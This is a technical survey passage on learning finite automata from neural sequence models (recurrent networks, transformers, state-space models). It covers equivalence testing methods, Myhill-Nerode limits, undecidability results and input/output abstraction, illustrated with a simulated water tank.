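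If the system passes, the sequences in $W$ show that the $n$ sequences of part 1 reach $n$ different states of the system. The system has at most $k$ other states, each at most $k$ steps from one of these, so the middle parts reach them all. The tests then apply every input in each state and use $W$ to check where it leads.

There are at most $n \cdot |I|^{k+1} \cdot |W|$ longest tests, where $|I|$ is the number of inputs and $k$ is the number of extra states. Tests that are prefixes of longer ones add no information. The number of tests grows exponentially with $k$.

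The first hypothesis for the tank has only one state, so $W$ has no states to separate and adds no inputs. With $m = 9$, the suite contains every word of nine inputs, and the hypothesis passes all 512. This would prove equivalence if the tank had at most nine states, but it has more. With $m = 10$, the suite contains all 1,024 words of ten inputs, including ten fills, which exposes the fault. If the system had ten inputs instead of two, the same bound would require ten billion words.

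Once $L^*$ has processed the separating word, its hypothesis has ten states, and a run of nine fills distinguishes all of them. With $m = 10$, the new suite needs 20 tests, one for each combination of state and input, each ending in nine fills. Under that bound, these tests are enough to prove that the model is exact. Allowing for five more states raises the number of tests to 640.

The bound is a weakness even for a small system. In the earlier example, a tank has four levels, and its alarm also sounds after ten drains in a row if the tank has ever been full. With a bound of four states, the suite has eight tests, and the hypothesis passes them all even though it lacks the ten-drain rule. The suite doesn't include ten drains from a full tank until the user allows nine extra states, which brings it to about 4,000 tests.

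Muškardin points out that a specification with ten states doesn't justify a bound of ten, because faults in an implementation often add states. This is especially true of trained networks. He reports a network that learned the language of strings made up only of 1s, which needs two states, but whose behaviour took at least 46 states to describe. With a two-state hypothesis, a bound of 46 means middle parts of up to 44 inputs, and there are about 17.6 trillion of the longest ones. Any recurrent network that runs on a computer has a valid bound, but it's too large to be useful. A hidden state of 100 numbers with 32 bits each, for example, can take at most $2^{3200}$ values.

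Several methods use fewer tests but keep the bound. The Wp-method (Fujiwara et al., 1991) uses all of $W$ only until it has confirmed the states. It then checks the remaining transitions using only the sequences that separate the expected target state from the others. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) sorts the inputs into classes and uses one input per class in the middle part, which makes the base of the exponential smaller. It still checks every transition with the full alphabet.

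Kruger and colleagues study systems in which an error output is followed only by further errors. A test for such a system can stop at the first error, and the shortened suite stays complete for all machines that behave this way. Together with knowledge of which inputs lead to errors, this speeds up learning by one or more orders of magnitude. Using this method on a neural simulator is risky, though. Even if "failed" is always followed by "failed" in the training data, the network may output something else after an error, and tests that stop at the first error can't detect this.

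### Tests that start from the hypothesis

In the Random-W method, each test goes to a state of the hypothesis, takes a random walk from there, and ends with a random sequence from $W$. The user sets the number of tests per state and the length of the walk. Several walks therefore start from every known state, but the method doesn't try every possible walk, so it can't prove equivalence. It also has no PAC guarantee, because the distribution of the test words changes with each hypothesis.

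Random-W also offers no advantage on the tank's first hypothesis, which has only a start state, so it reduces to random words and is just as likely to miss the alarm. It helps once the hypothesis has more states. Suppose the learner knows all ten levels, but the simulator has a defect that appears only when a full tank receives drain, fill, drain, drain, drain. Random words of 14 inputs trigger the defect once in 16,384 tries. Random-W with walks of five inputs starts a tenth of its walks at the full tank, and one in 32 of those follows the right sequence, so about one test in 320 finds the defect.

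The tests can also use knowledge about the system. Muškardin's *transition-focus* method walks through the hypothesis and usually chooses inputs that lead to a different state (80% of the time with its parameter at 0.2). This suits a system where most inputs do nothing, such as a checker for matching parentheses that ignores letters. Kruger and colleagues choose between several test suites while testing, favoring those that have already produced separating words. Other methods steer the tests towards runs that come close to violating a stated property.

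*Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) adds tests from a fuzzer, a program that makes new inputs by changing old ones. Fuzzers for ordinary software usually keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code. A neural network performs nearly the same calculations for every input, so code coverage is of little use for detecting new behaviour.

### Comparing the hypothesis with the network's hidden states

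The methods so far treat the system as a black box, but with a recurrent network we can also read the hidden state. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) use the hidden state to answer equivalence queries for networks that accept or reject words.

Their method divides the space of hidden vectors into regions. At first, one region covers everything. Treating the regions as states gives a second automaton, the *abstraction*, in which the transitions out of a region follow the first hidden vector that reached it. The method explores the abstraction from the network's initial vector and follows the same words through the hypothesis:

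1. If the network and the hypothesis disagree on the word that led to the current vector, return it as a separating word.
2. If two words $w_1$ and $w_2$ lead to the same region but to different states of the hypothesis, find a suffix $s$ that separates those two states in the hypothesis, and run $w_1 s$ and $w_2 s$ on the network.
3. If the network disagrees with the hypothesis on either of these, return that word.
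4. Otherwise the network itself treats $w_1$ and $w_2$ differently, so the region is too large. Fit a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary with the widest possible margin, to split the region in two. Then start the exploration again.
5. If the exploration ends without a conflict, accept the hypothesis.

Every separating word found this way is genuine, because it has been checked on the network. But Weiss and colleagues state that a hypothesis that agrees with the abstraction may not be equivalent to the network. The abstraction follows only one hidden vector from each region, and another vector in the same region may lead to a different region.

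In the tank example, the method can stop after only three words. Suppose the network accepts a word as long as it sets off no alarm, and the first hypothesis has one state and accepts every word. This hypothesis can't send two words to different states, so step 2 never applies and the single region is never too large. The method checks the empty word, one fill and one drain, finds no disagreement, and accepts the hypothesis.

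Weiss and colleagues added two precautions against this weakness. The user supplies one accepted word and one rejected word, which the method tries on every hypothesis. The first split also divides the space along several dimensions at once, typically seven to ten, to create many regions early. For the tank, only the supplied words help with the first hypothesis, and the rejected word has to contain an alarm, so someone must already have found one in the training data or by random sampling.

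Weiss and colleagues trained one network on each of the seven *Tomita grammars*, a standard set of simple languages over 0 and 1, and the method recovered the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. In a larger experiment with 54 randomly generated languages, 36 extractions ended with exactly the language the network had learned from. One ended much too early, with a two-state automaton that was a poor match.

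They then compared the method with random sampling on a language of balanced parentheses mixed with letters, over an alphabet of 28 symbols. Random words seldom contain nested parentheses. For example, only one of the 614,656 words of length 4 is "(())". Each method had 400 seconds per network. On one network, the white-box method found ten separating words, most of which added one more level of nesting to the automaton learned by $L^*$. The white-box method's automata followed the language to depth 8 and agreed with both networks on 99.98% of the training words. The automata from random sampling followed it to depths 2 and 3 and agreed with the networks on 87% and 94% of those words.

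The white-box method also found an unbalanced word that the network accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training words correctly. A network for simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words correctly but accepted "25.net". Random sampling found no separating word for that network beyond the one supplied at the start.

### Three methods on the same networks

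Muškardin compared guided tests, PAC sampling and the white-box method. All three used $L^*$ and differed only in how they answered equivalence queries. For the Tomita grammars, he trained networks with two hidden layers of 50 units until they made no mistakes on the training and validation data, and he gave each extraction 500 seconds. He measured accuracy by the size of the final automaton. $L^*$ adds a state only on evidence from the network, so a larger automaton captures more of the differences in the network's behaviour.

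The cells below give the number of separating words and the number of states in the final automaton. The third column gives the size of the smallest automaton for the grammar itself.

| Grammar | Accepted words | Grammar's states | White-box | PAC sampling | Guided tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | only 1s | 2 | 1 / 2 | 4 / 25 | 11 / 46 |
| 2 | 10 repeated | 3 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 8 | 11 / 44 |
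| 3 | no odd run of 1s with an odd run of 0s later | 5 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 5 | 85 / 3,945 |
| 4 | no 000 | 4 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 |
| 5 | even number of 0s and of 1s | 4 | 3 / 5 | 6 / 32 | 115 / 4,953 |
| 6 | 0s minus 1s divisible by 3 | 3 | 67 / 11,975 | 6 / 318 | 121 / 15,084 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 5 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 5 | 7 / 33 |

Guided tests found words that the network got wrong for every grammar except grammar 4. The white-box method found such words only for grammar 6. On grammars 1 to 4 it returned an automaton of the same size as the grammar's own automaton, which would look perfect to anyone who knew the grammar. On grammar 7 it stopped at two states, although the grammar needs five.

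Each row of the table reports one run that Muškardin chose as representative, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary. The size of the automata with thousands of states probably depends more on the time limit than on the network, since learning may never end if no finite automaton matches the network. Size also doesn't measure how often an automaton is wrong. For example, the five-state automaton that PAC sampling returned for grammar 3 may well be right on more than 99.9% of random words.

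For grammar 3, Muškardin also counted how many tests each hypothesis survived. Both black-box methods refuted each of their first two hypotheses within ten tests, and both then proposed the five-state automaton of the grammar. Refuting that automaton took 33,929 random words and 1,428 guided tests. Once the hypothesis includes the first mistake, tests can start from there. After that, guided testing never needed more than 124 tests per hypothesis, while random sampling needed 20,143 and then 30,111. Random sampling stopped at 46 states, and guided testing reached 431.

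The sampling figures don't fit the stated settings, however. Muškardin gives $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, with word lengths from 4 to 20. With these settings, the formula allows at most 6,685 test words for the third hypothesis, so a run that reached 33,929 words must have had a larger budget. This may explain why PAC sampling reached 46 states here but stopped at five in the table.

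For balanced parentheses, Muškardin let the other two methods finish and then tried to refute their automata with guided tests. The white-box method had stopped after finding two separating words, "))" and "(())". Random-W then found six more, each in under five seconds, and the transition-focus method found six in a few hundredths of a second each. Several of the words the white-box method had missed are balanced and nested three deep, such as "((ik()fa))". The same method had reached depth 8 in the experiments of Weiss and colleagues, so its success seems to depend heavily on the network.

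PAC sampling also found two separating words for this language, after 8 and 2,163 tests. Random-W then found a mistake in the resulting automaton after 166 tests on average, and the transition-focus method never needed more than 14. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, words from the sampled distribution should take at least 1,000 tests on average to find a mistake. The guided tests can find one sooner without contradicting the PAC guarantee because they draw their words from a different distribution.

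Muškardin recommends guided tests when nobody knows how people will use the system. Guided tests found more mistakes in these experiments, but when they stop finding any, the user has no bound on the remaining error. PAC sampling gives a bound for one distribution, and the user can run it on the final hypothesis after the guided tests. This takes $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ words, or 461 when $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, provided that the user draws fresh words and doesn't change the hypothesis afterwards.

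## When a neural sequence model has no equivalent finite automaton

$L^*$ is guaranteed to finish only if some finite automaton behaves exactly like the system being learned. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, gives the condition for such an automaton to exist. Call the inputs that a system has read since its last reset its *history*. Two histories are *equivalent* if every possible continuation produces the same outputs after one as after the other. For Mealy machines, the theorem states that a finite machine can reproduce a system exactly if and only if the system's histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest such machine has one state for each class.

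In one direction of the proof, a machine with $n$ states allows at most $n$ classes, for the same reason that it allows at most $n$ different rows in an observation table. In the other direction, the classes themselves can serve as states. An input $i$ leads from the class of a history $u$ to the class of $u$ followed by $i$. The choice of $u$ within its class doesn't matter, because equivalent histories remain equivalent after the same input.

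To show that no equivalent finite automaton exists, one has to find infinitely many histories that all have different futures. An observation table isn't enough because it has finitely many rows.

### Counters, parentheses and real numbers

A simulator of a tank with unlimited capacity has no equivalent finite automaton if a fill always outputs "ok" and a drain outputs "ok" when there is water and "empty" when there is none. After $k$ fills of an empty tank, the first "empty" comes on drain $k+1$, so each water level needs its own state. Equivalence depends only on the outputs. If draining an empty tank also output "ok", one state would be enough, even if the simulator's hidden state still kept an exact count of the water.

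Balanced parentheses work in the same way. After $k$ opening brackets, a run of closing brackets completes the word only if it has length $k$. If nesting can't go deeper than $d$, there are $d+2$ classes: one for each depth from 0 to $d$, and one for words that no continuation can balance. With two types of bracket, the order of the open brackets matters too, and the number of classes rises to $2^{d+1}$. For $d = 10$, the minimal automaton has 2,048 states instead of 12.

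A simulator that accumulates a real number can have infinitely many classes even if the number is bounded. Suppose a tank holds 10 litres, a fill adds 1 litre and a drain removes $\sqrt{2}$ litres. The simulator refuses a fill that would overflow the tank and outputs "alarm". It refuses a drain that would need more water than the tank contains and outputs "empty". For any two different volumes, however close, some sequence of fills and drains gives different outputs. If the outputs don't differ earlier, the sequence brings one volume above 9 litres and leaves the other at or below 9, so the next fill sets off the alarm for only one of them. If a drain removes 1.4 litres instead, all volumes are multiples of 0.2 and 51 states are enough. At 1.41 litres the machine needs 1,001 states, and at 1.414 litres it needs 5,001.

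A model whose hidden state takes infinitely many values can still be equivalent to a small automaton. Let $h_{t+1} = h_t/2 + u_t$ with $h_0 = 0$, where each input $u_t$ is 0 or 1, and let an alarm sound when the new value is at least 1.5. This happens exactly when the last two inputs were both 1, so an automaton needs only two states, to record whether the previous input was 0 or 1. If the threshold is $\sqrt{2}$ instead, no finite automaton is equivalent. For every $n$, there is a sequence of $n$ inputs after which the alarm sounds exactly when the current value is at least the remainder of $2^n\sqrt{2}$ after division by 2. These remainders never repeat, so they divide the reachable values into infinitely many classes that an automaton would have to distinguish.

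A network can also drift as its error accumulates. Suppose it simulates the four-level tank correctly for 500 inputs, then sounds the alarm one level too early. An exact Mealy machine has to track the level and count the inputs up to 500, which takes about 2,000 states. If the error kept changing and never settled into a repeating pattern, no finite machine could reproduce the network exactly. Tests of up to 500 inputs can't distinguish either network from the four-state machine.

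### The finite-precision objection

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so a recurrent network running on one has finitely many possible hidden states. A transformer with a limited context window can read only finitely many different histories. Strictly speaking, then, every network in use has an equivalent finite automaton.

A network with a fixed number of hidden values stored in finite precision has an equivalent finite automaton, but the automaton is usually too large to learn or check, even if the hidden state is a single number. Suppose a network uses one 32-bit floating-point number to track the level of a tank with no upper limit, and each input adds or drains one unit. The count stops at $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, because adding 1 to that number no longer changes it. The exact automaton therefore has 16,777,217 states and about 33.6 million transitions. To find where a transition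 leads, a learner has to fill the tank to the right level, take the transition, and count the drains until the tank is empty, which takes about 17 million steps on average. At a million steps per second, checking all the transitions would take about 18 years.

The unlimited counter is also the better description because it is exact for every sequence of up to 16 million inputs, while a thousand-state machine makes errors after a thousand fills and a thousand drains.

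### What each architecture can express

Most of the theory on recurrent networks distinguishes between unlimited and fixed precision. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) review the main results in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*. With unlimited precision, a simple recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved this by storing a stack of bits in one hidden unit, as the digits of a fraction in base 4. Adding a bit divides the fraction by 4 and adds a new first digit, and removing a bit reverses this. Two such stacks are enough for a Turing machine. However, each digit takes two bits, so a 32-bit number can hold at most 16 digits.

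Marzouk and de la Higuera cite a result by Korsky and colleagues that, with fixed precision, single-layer networks with the ReLU activation function (which replaces negative numbers with zero) and gated recurrent units (GRUs) are equivalent to DFAs. Weiss and colleagues showed that long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) can simulate machines with counters, while standard simple recurrent networks and GRUs can't. An LSTM can keep adding 1 to its memory cell, but a GRU's state stays within a fixed range, so successive counts get closer and closer together. In 32-bit arithmetic the LSTM's counter is finite too, but a learner will never reach its limit.

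*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) cites a proof that a transformer variant in which each position attends to only one earlier position recognizes exactly the *star-free* languages. These are the sets of words that can be built from single symbols using union, concatenation and complement, but not unlimited repetition. All of them are regular, so this variant always has an equivalent DFA. It can't recognize Parity, the set of binary words with an odd number of 1s, although a two-state DFA can. Ordinary transformers can express Parity, but several experiments found that they don't learn it from data. An architecture's expressive power is therefore a poor guide to the automaton of a particular trained network.

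A *state-space model*, in its basic form, updates a vector $x$ and computes an output $y$ by

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + B\mu(t), \qquad y(t) = Cx(t),$$

where $\mu(t)$ encodes the input. With a single number as its state, $A = 1$, and $B$ adding 1 for a fill and subtracting 1 for a drain, the model is a counter, and a threshold on its output already gives it infinitely many classes. Yet it can't run the four-level tank with one vector $v_k$ for each level $k$. A drain leads to level 0 from both level 0 and level 1, so $Av_0$ and $Av_1$ would have to be equal. A fill would then lead to the same vector from both levels, although it should lead to level 1 from one and level 2 from the other.

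Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, prove that every Moore machine can nevertheless be realized exactly in this form. Their vector $x$ has one entry per state, with a 1 for the current state and 0 elsewhere, and $A$ is the identity matrix. The vector $\mu$ has one entry for each pair of state and input. The matching column of $B$ has $-1$ for the old state and $+1$ for the new one, so adding it to $x$ moves the 1 to the new state's entry.

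The construction works because $\mu(t)$ contains the current state as well as the input. Something outside the two equations has to combine the state and input at every step, which supplies the dependence that the linear update lacks. The proof therefore shows that a state-space model can run a Moore machine if its state is fed back as part of its input, but not that an ordinary state-space model, which receives only the input, can do so.

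*Symbolic Feedforward Networks for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (Dhayalkar, 2025) applies a similar idea to automata with random transitions. The network has one layer for each input symbol, and that layer multiplies a vector of state probabilities by the symbol's transition matrix. Such a network is an automaton in matrix form, so its equivalence to an automaton is little evidence about networks with a different design.

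### Deciding whether a network and an automaton agree

According to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), a polynomial-time algorithm can check whether two DFAs are equivalent, but for nondeterministic automata, which may have several next states for the same input, the problem is PSPACE-complete and has no known efficient algorithm.

For recurrent networks it can be impossible. Marzouk and de la Higuera study language models, which give each word a weight by multiplying the probabilities of its symbols and of its ending. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every simple ReLU network with unlimited precision and every probabilistic automaton, whether the two give all words the same weights. The proof goes as follows:

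1. Take any Turing machine and any input for it. Build a network whose hidden state simulates the machine on that input, with one unit that stays at 0 until the machine halts.
2. Give the network an alphabet with a single letter, *a*. As long as the unit is 0, the network assigns probability ½ to another *a* and ½ to the end of the word, so a word of $n$ letters has weight $1/2^{n+1}$.
3. Build an automaton with a single state that assigns these same weights to all words.
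4. The network and the automaton are equivalent exactly if the Turing machine never halts, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this in general.

It follows that no algorithm can compute a distance between such networks and automata either, because a distance is zero exactly when the two are equivalent. The same paper also shows that no algorithm can decide in general, given a DFA and a threshold, whether the network assigns a weight above the threshold to any word that the DFA accepts. A safety check has to answer this question when the DFA accepts the forbidden words.

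These proofs use networks designed to be difficult, with hidden values of unlimited precision. Marzouk and de la Higuera left open whether equivalence is also undecidable for other activation functions, such as the sigmoid. The problem becomes decidable if only words up to a given length are compared, since there are finitely many of them, but it is still EXP-hard, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

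If a model's weights add up to 1 over all words, an algorithm can decide whether any word's weight in the network differs from its weight in the automaton by more than a tolerance $c$. It goes through the words one by one until both the network and the automaton have used up at least $1-c$ of their total weight. Every remaining word has a weight of at most $c$ in both, so the two weights can't differ by more than $c$. But this tolerance is very loose for long words. If a model gives each of two symbols a probability of at most ½, no word of length 10 weighs more than 1/1,024, so with $c = 0.001$ the check permits almost any error on such words.

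Deciding the same question for words up to a given length is NP-hard, and remains so for LSTMs, GRUs and networks whose numbers have only two bits, so finite precision doesn't make the comparison easy. However, the network in this proof has no memory. The difficulty comes from the automaton, which is nondeterministic and encodes a logical formula, so the result doesn't extend to the deterministic automata that $L^*$ produces.

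### What L* does without a finite target

If the system has infinitely many classes, there is always another separating word, so a perfect teacher would keep $L^*$ running forever.

For the topless tank, a hypothesis with $n$ states treats every level from $n-1$ upwards as level $n-1$. The shortest separating word is $n$ fills followed by $n$ drains, and learning from it adds one state. If test words have at most 100 inputs, learning can't get past 51 states, because the next separating word has 102 inputs. The number 51 therefore comes from the limit on test length, not from the simulator. The 51-state automaton is exact for every sequence, however long, that never raises the water above level 50, so a model checker's result for the automaton also holds for the simulator on these sequences. An automaton with an added counter would describe the whole tank in a few lines, and some learners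 can produce automata with clocks or continuous variables.

In practice, the user has to decide when to stop. Muškardin suggests limiting the number of rounds or states, or the running time, or testing only the part of the input space that matters. For balanced parentheses, he limited the nesting depth of the test words. For a safety property, one can test only the sequences that the property covers.

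The hypotheses for his network on the third Tomita grammar grew quickly, from the grammar's five-state automaton to 60 states and then 350. This growth proves that the network has at least 350 classes, but not that it has infinitely many, because a very large finite machine would look the same. A hypothesis that has stopped growing doesn't prove that the number of classes is finite either, because any finite set of deterministic traces fits some finite automaton, such as the tree of the traces themselves.

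### Automata from transformers

In 2024, two groups extracted automata from small transformers using the white-box method of Weiss and colleagues. That method needs a state vector, which a transformer doesn't carry from step to step. Adriaensen and Maene instead used the activations just before the output layer, which summarize the sequence read so far. They trained one-layer transformers on 10,000 sequences of length 32 to predict the state of a known automaton, tested them on sequences of length 100, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds.

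For four of the seven languages, the transformer was at least 99.6% accurate on the last ten positions, and the method recovered the exact target automaton in all three runs. On Parity, the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average and got only 46% of the last ten positions right. Yet in two of the three runs the method returned the correct two-state machine. That machine agreed with the transformer on about half of the last positions, which is no better than guessing.

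This is the same situation as the drifting simulator described earlier, but in a real network. The search ended before it reached the lengths at which the transformer fails, so the automaton describes the language the experimenters intended the transformer to learn. In the third run, the search did find a mistake, but the method ran out of time with a large automaton.

The method was more informative about transformers trained only on valid sequences. For the language of words made up only of 1s, the transformer got all of the last ten positions wrong, and the extracted machine matched it exactly. The machine lacked the "garbage" state that a word enters after its first 0, because no training example reached that state. A user who looked only at the training data would not have noticed the problem.

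Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained a recurrent network to imitate a BERT-type transformer, which classifies whole sequences, and then extracted a DFA from the recurrent network. When the transformer had learned its language perfectly, the DFA agreed with it on every test sequence. For four languages that the transformer failed to learn, including the binary numbers divisible by 3 or by 5, agreement was between 69% and 76%. Adriaensen and Maene consider the intermediate network unnecessary, and object that the DFA's states match those of the recurrent network rather than the transformer.

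The figures for Parity are hard to explain, because one would expect the DFA to reproduce the errors of the recurrent network it came from. The DFA agreed with the transformer on 99.6% of the sequences, but the recurrent network agreed with it on only 50%.

The automata for poorly learned languages had around 30 states, though fewer than 10 would be enough to describe the language. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transformers memorize sequences in these cases, whereas they describe the automata extracted from recurrent networks as generally simple. But Muškardin's guided tests found thousands of states in recurrent networks with perfect training accuracy. The contrast may therefore come more from how thoroughly people tested the recurrent networks than from the architecture.

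### Learning automata and training state-space models on the same tasks

Fishell and colleagues compared automata learning with training a network on systems known to be finite-state. They took specifications from SYNTCOMP, a competition for programs that build controllers automatically, and used a tool to convert each one into a finite machine. They then tested three methods for recovering the machine's behaviour. $L^*$ queried the machine and used random walks as tests. RPNI, a passive state-merging algorithm, received between 5,000 and 30,000 traces of length 20. The state-space models started from random parameters and trained on 9,000 such traces for up to 1,000 passes.

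| Method | Systems reproduced perfectly | Reported samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $L^*$ | 77.3% | about 900 to 1.05 million |
| RPNI | 56.0% | 5,000 to 30,000 |
| State-space model | 33.3% | 0.9 to 8.1 million |

Fishell and colleagues conclude that state-space models need orders of magnitude more data. But they multiply 9,000 traces by the number of training passes, so they count each trace again every time training reuses it. None of the models saw more than 9,000 different training traces, fewer than RPNI received for some systems. The comparison shows that training these models takes far more processing and still gives worse results, but not how many new traces they would need to catch up.

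The automata learners also had an advantage, since every target was a small, noise-free machine of the type they are designed to learn. Even so, $L^*$ ran out of time on a number of systems, and RPNI was erratic. For one kitchen timer, RPNI's accuracy was 11% with 5,000 traces, 29% with 15,000, 14% with 20,000 and 94% with 30,000.

Fishell and colleagues then clustered the hidden vectors of a state-space model that reproduced all its test traces, and compared the clusters with the true states of the machine. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.41. They conclude that training doesn't recover the state structure.

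This evidence is weaker than it looks because the clusters were based on only two principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. States that overlap there may be well separated in the full space. A network also doesn't need one compact cluster per state. In the halving example above, infinitely many hidden values make up just two classes. The Myhill-Nerode criterion concerns outputs, and the model's outputs were correct on every test trace. But these traces had only 20 steps, so they don't show whether the model is equivalent to the machine on longer ones.

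In a final experiment, Fishell and colleagues trained state-space models on a task that no finite automaton can represent. An arbiter, which decides who may use a shared resource, could give no user more than 3 grants above the average. A user can fall behind by any amount and later catch up, so the arbiter has to count without limit. Some models started from the exact construction for the ordinary arbiter, with a little noise added, and others started from random parameters. The models started from the construction reached 90% test accuracy 243 passes earlier on average. For one arbiter with five users, they were close to perfect after 300 passes, while the randomly started models were at 60% after 950. The exact construction needs one input entry for each pair of state and input, and some larger arbiters exceeded the graphics card's memory.

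The test traces were finite recordings of the same kind as the training traces. A large enough finite automaton would have produced the same outputs, so the accuracy figures don't show that any of the models counts correctly beyond the lengths it was trained on.

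## Turning continuous signals into finite alphabets

The tank simulators so far took "fill" or "drain" as input and returned a word. Most neural simulators take and return numbers, such as a valve setting of 0.73 and a water level of 1.92 litres. A mapper translates between these numbers and the learner's symbols, so what the learner can find out depends on the mapper.

### What a mapper does

Aichernig, Bloem and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Behavior Model of Hybrid Systems*, describe a mapper with five parts:

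- a finite set of input symbols,
- a function $c$ that turns each input symbol into a concrete value and a duration,
- a finite set of output symbols,
- a function that turns each concrete output into one of these symbols,
- a set of output symbols that signal a broken safety requirement or assumption.

Once a symbol from the last set appears, the mapper repeats it until the next reset, so the learner doesn't explore what happens after a crash.

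The water level in a simulated tank can be any number from 0 to 3 litres. A valve adds up to 2 litres per second, and a drain removes 1 litre per second, or whatever is left. If a fill would take the water above 3 litres, the simulator blocks it and raises an alarm. The simulator returns the level and the alarm signal after every second. One possible mapper sets $c(\textit{fill})$ to 1 litre per second for one second, uses one second of draining as its other input, and passes only "ok" or "alarm" to the learner. The learner then finds the four-state machine from the earlier examples.

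A mapper can turn outputs into symbols by comparing a signal with thresholds, evaluating a predicate over several signals, or finding the nearest cluster in recorded data. CASTLE, which learns Markov decision processes from the trajectories of reinforcement learning agents, uses clusters, while falsification tools for controllers divide signals into ranges.

### What a coarse alphabet hides

Suppose the tank's wall cracks above 2.5 litres. The third fill takes the water to 3 litres, but the output is still "ok", so nobody can state the hazard in terms of the machine's outputs. The hazard would show up at the third fill if the mapper reported whether the level is above 2.5 litres. If it reported only whether the level is between 0 and 3 litres, the output would always be "yes", and a one-state machine would reproduce it exactly.

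Finer outputs show more detail but also add states to the machine. Even with coarse outputs, the machine may need infinitely many states. For example, in the earlier tank with a drain of $\sqrt{2}$ litres, the two refusal signals were enough to distinguish infinitely many levels.

A coarse input alphabet keeps the network from reaching some of its states. With fills and drains of exactly 1 litre, the level is always 0, 1, 2 or 3. If the simulator behaves wrongly between 2.4 and 2.6 litres, no sequence of these symbols can reveal the error, and even a perfect teacher would accept the four-state machine.

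When each symbol stands for one concrete signal, a result about the machine covers exactly the signals

$$c(i_1)\,c(i_2)\cdots c(i_k)$$

for input symbols $i_1, \ldots, i_k$. A PAC guarantee or a complete test suite has the same limit, because both concern sequences of symbols. If the valve can take any setting and the mapper uses only one, almost every signal the simulator could receive lies outside the result.

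### Two fill rates under one symbol

A mapper can instead use one symbol for a class of inputs. Suppose the valve has two settings, slow (1 litre per second) and fast (2 litres per second), and the symbol *fill* covers both. Each time the learner sends *fill*, the mapper picks a setting at random.

After two fills, the tank holds 2 litres if both were slow and 3 litres if only one was fast. If both were fast, the second fill would bring the water to 4 litres, so the alarm sounds. Although the simulator is deterministic, the same two symbols give "ok, ok" in three quarters of runs and "ok, alarm" in the rest, and no Mealy machine fits both answers.

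As with the sticking valve, a majority vote gives a wrong machine. For three fills, "ok, ok, alarm" is the answer in five runs out of eight, so the learned machine would raise the alarm on the third fill. The alarm comes on the fourth fill if all the fills are slow and on the second if all are fast. If the mapper always picked the slow setting, the conflict would disappear, but the machine would predict no alarm after two fills, even though two fast fills set it off.

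A policy takes observations as inputs, so dividing them into cells can give one input symbol several outputs. For example, a policy that drains a tank at 2.5 litres or more and fills it below that gives two outputs for the cell "2 to 3 litres". Dividing the outputs into cells causes no conflict for $L^*$ if every input symbol stands for one concrete input, because the input sequence then determines the outputs. Treating the output cells as states does cause a conflict. If the cells are divided at 1.5 litres, a slow fill that starts in the lower cell stays there if the tank is empty but reaches the upper cell if the tank holds 1 litre.

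In *Automata Learning Through Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement*, Aarts, Heidarian and colleagues prove a result for symbols that stand for classes of concrete values. If a hypothesis allows every behaviour that the system shows through the mapper, then translating it back into concrete signals gives a model that allows every behaviour of the system itself. In general, the translated hypothesis also allows behaviours the system doesn't have. For the tank, such a hypothesis has to allow both "ok" and "alarm" after the second fill, whichever settings the mapper picked. A safety property that holds for the translated hypothesis also holds for the simulator, but if the translated hypothesis has a run that breaks the property, the simulator may not have that run. The model is exact if the hypothesis is deterministic and each output symbol determines the concrete output. Symbols that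 stand for ranges of water levels don't meet the second condition.

The theorem applies only if the hypothesis covers every concrete input in each class. Aarts and colleagues test this by picking concrete inputs at random, and leave open whether this is a good test.

### Splitting a symbol when answers conflict

When a mapper caused conflicts, engineers used to refine it by hand and start learning again. Howar, Steffen and Merten (2011), in *Automata Learning with Automated Alphabet Abstraction Refinement*, made the refinement part of the learning algorithm. For the tank with two settings, it works like this:

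1. Each symbol gets one concrete representative, here the slow setting for *fill*. The learner uses only representatives in its output queries, so these never conflict.
2. Tests of the hypothesis may use any concrete input. The test "fast, fast" ends in an alarm that the hypothesis doesn't predict.
3. The algorithm replaces the inputs in this word with their representatives, one at a time from the left, until the last output changes. "Slow, fast" ends in "ok", so the first replacement already changes it.
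4. Fast and slow therefore need different symbols. The algorithm records the evidence, called a *witness*: the two inputs, and what comes before and after them (here nothing before and a fast fill after).
5. Every input in the class that behaves like the fast setting in this place moves to a new symbol, and the others stay.

If replacing all the inputs leaves the last output unchanged, the alphabet is adequate and the hypothesis needs another state. The tank's final machine has four states and three input symbols.

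With a perfect teacher, the algorithm ends with the coarsest alphabet that refines the original one and causes no conflicts. The number of rounds is at most the number of states plus the number of symbols in the final machine, which is seven for the tank. The algorithm can also succeed on a system with infinitely many states, as Howar and colleagues show with a program that numbers its messages without limit. After a test with messages 72 and 73, the algorithm splits the symbol for "message" into one for even numbers and one for odd numbers, and a machine with four states then models the program exactly.

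The algorithm terminates only if some finite alphabet removes all the conflicts. No such alphabet exists if the tank's valve can take any setting up to 2 litres per second. The first witness separates settings above 1 litre per second from the rest, because only those overflow the tank when a fast fill follows. But for any two different settings, some further fills set off the alarm after one and not the other, so the algorithm would keep splitting forever. The algorithm also assumes that the concrete system is deterministic, so a simulator that samples its outputs could cause splits unrelated to the inputs.

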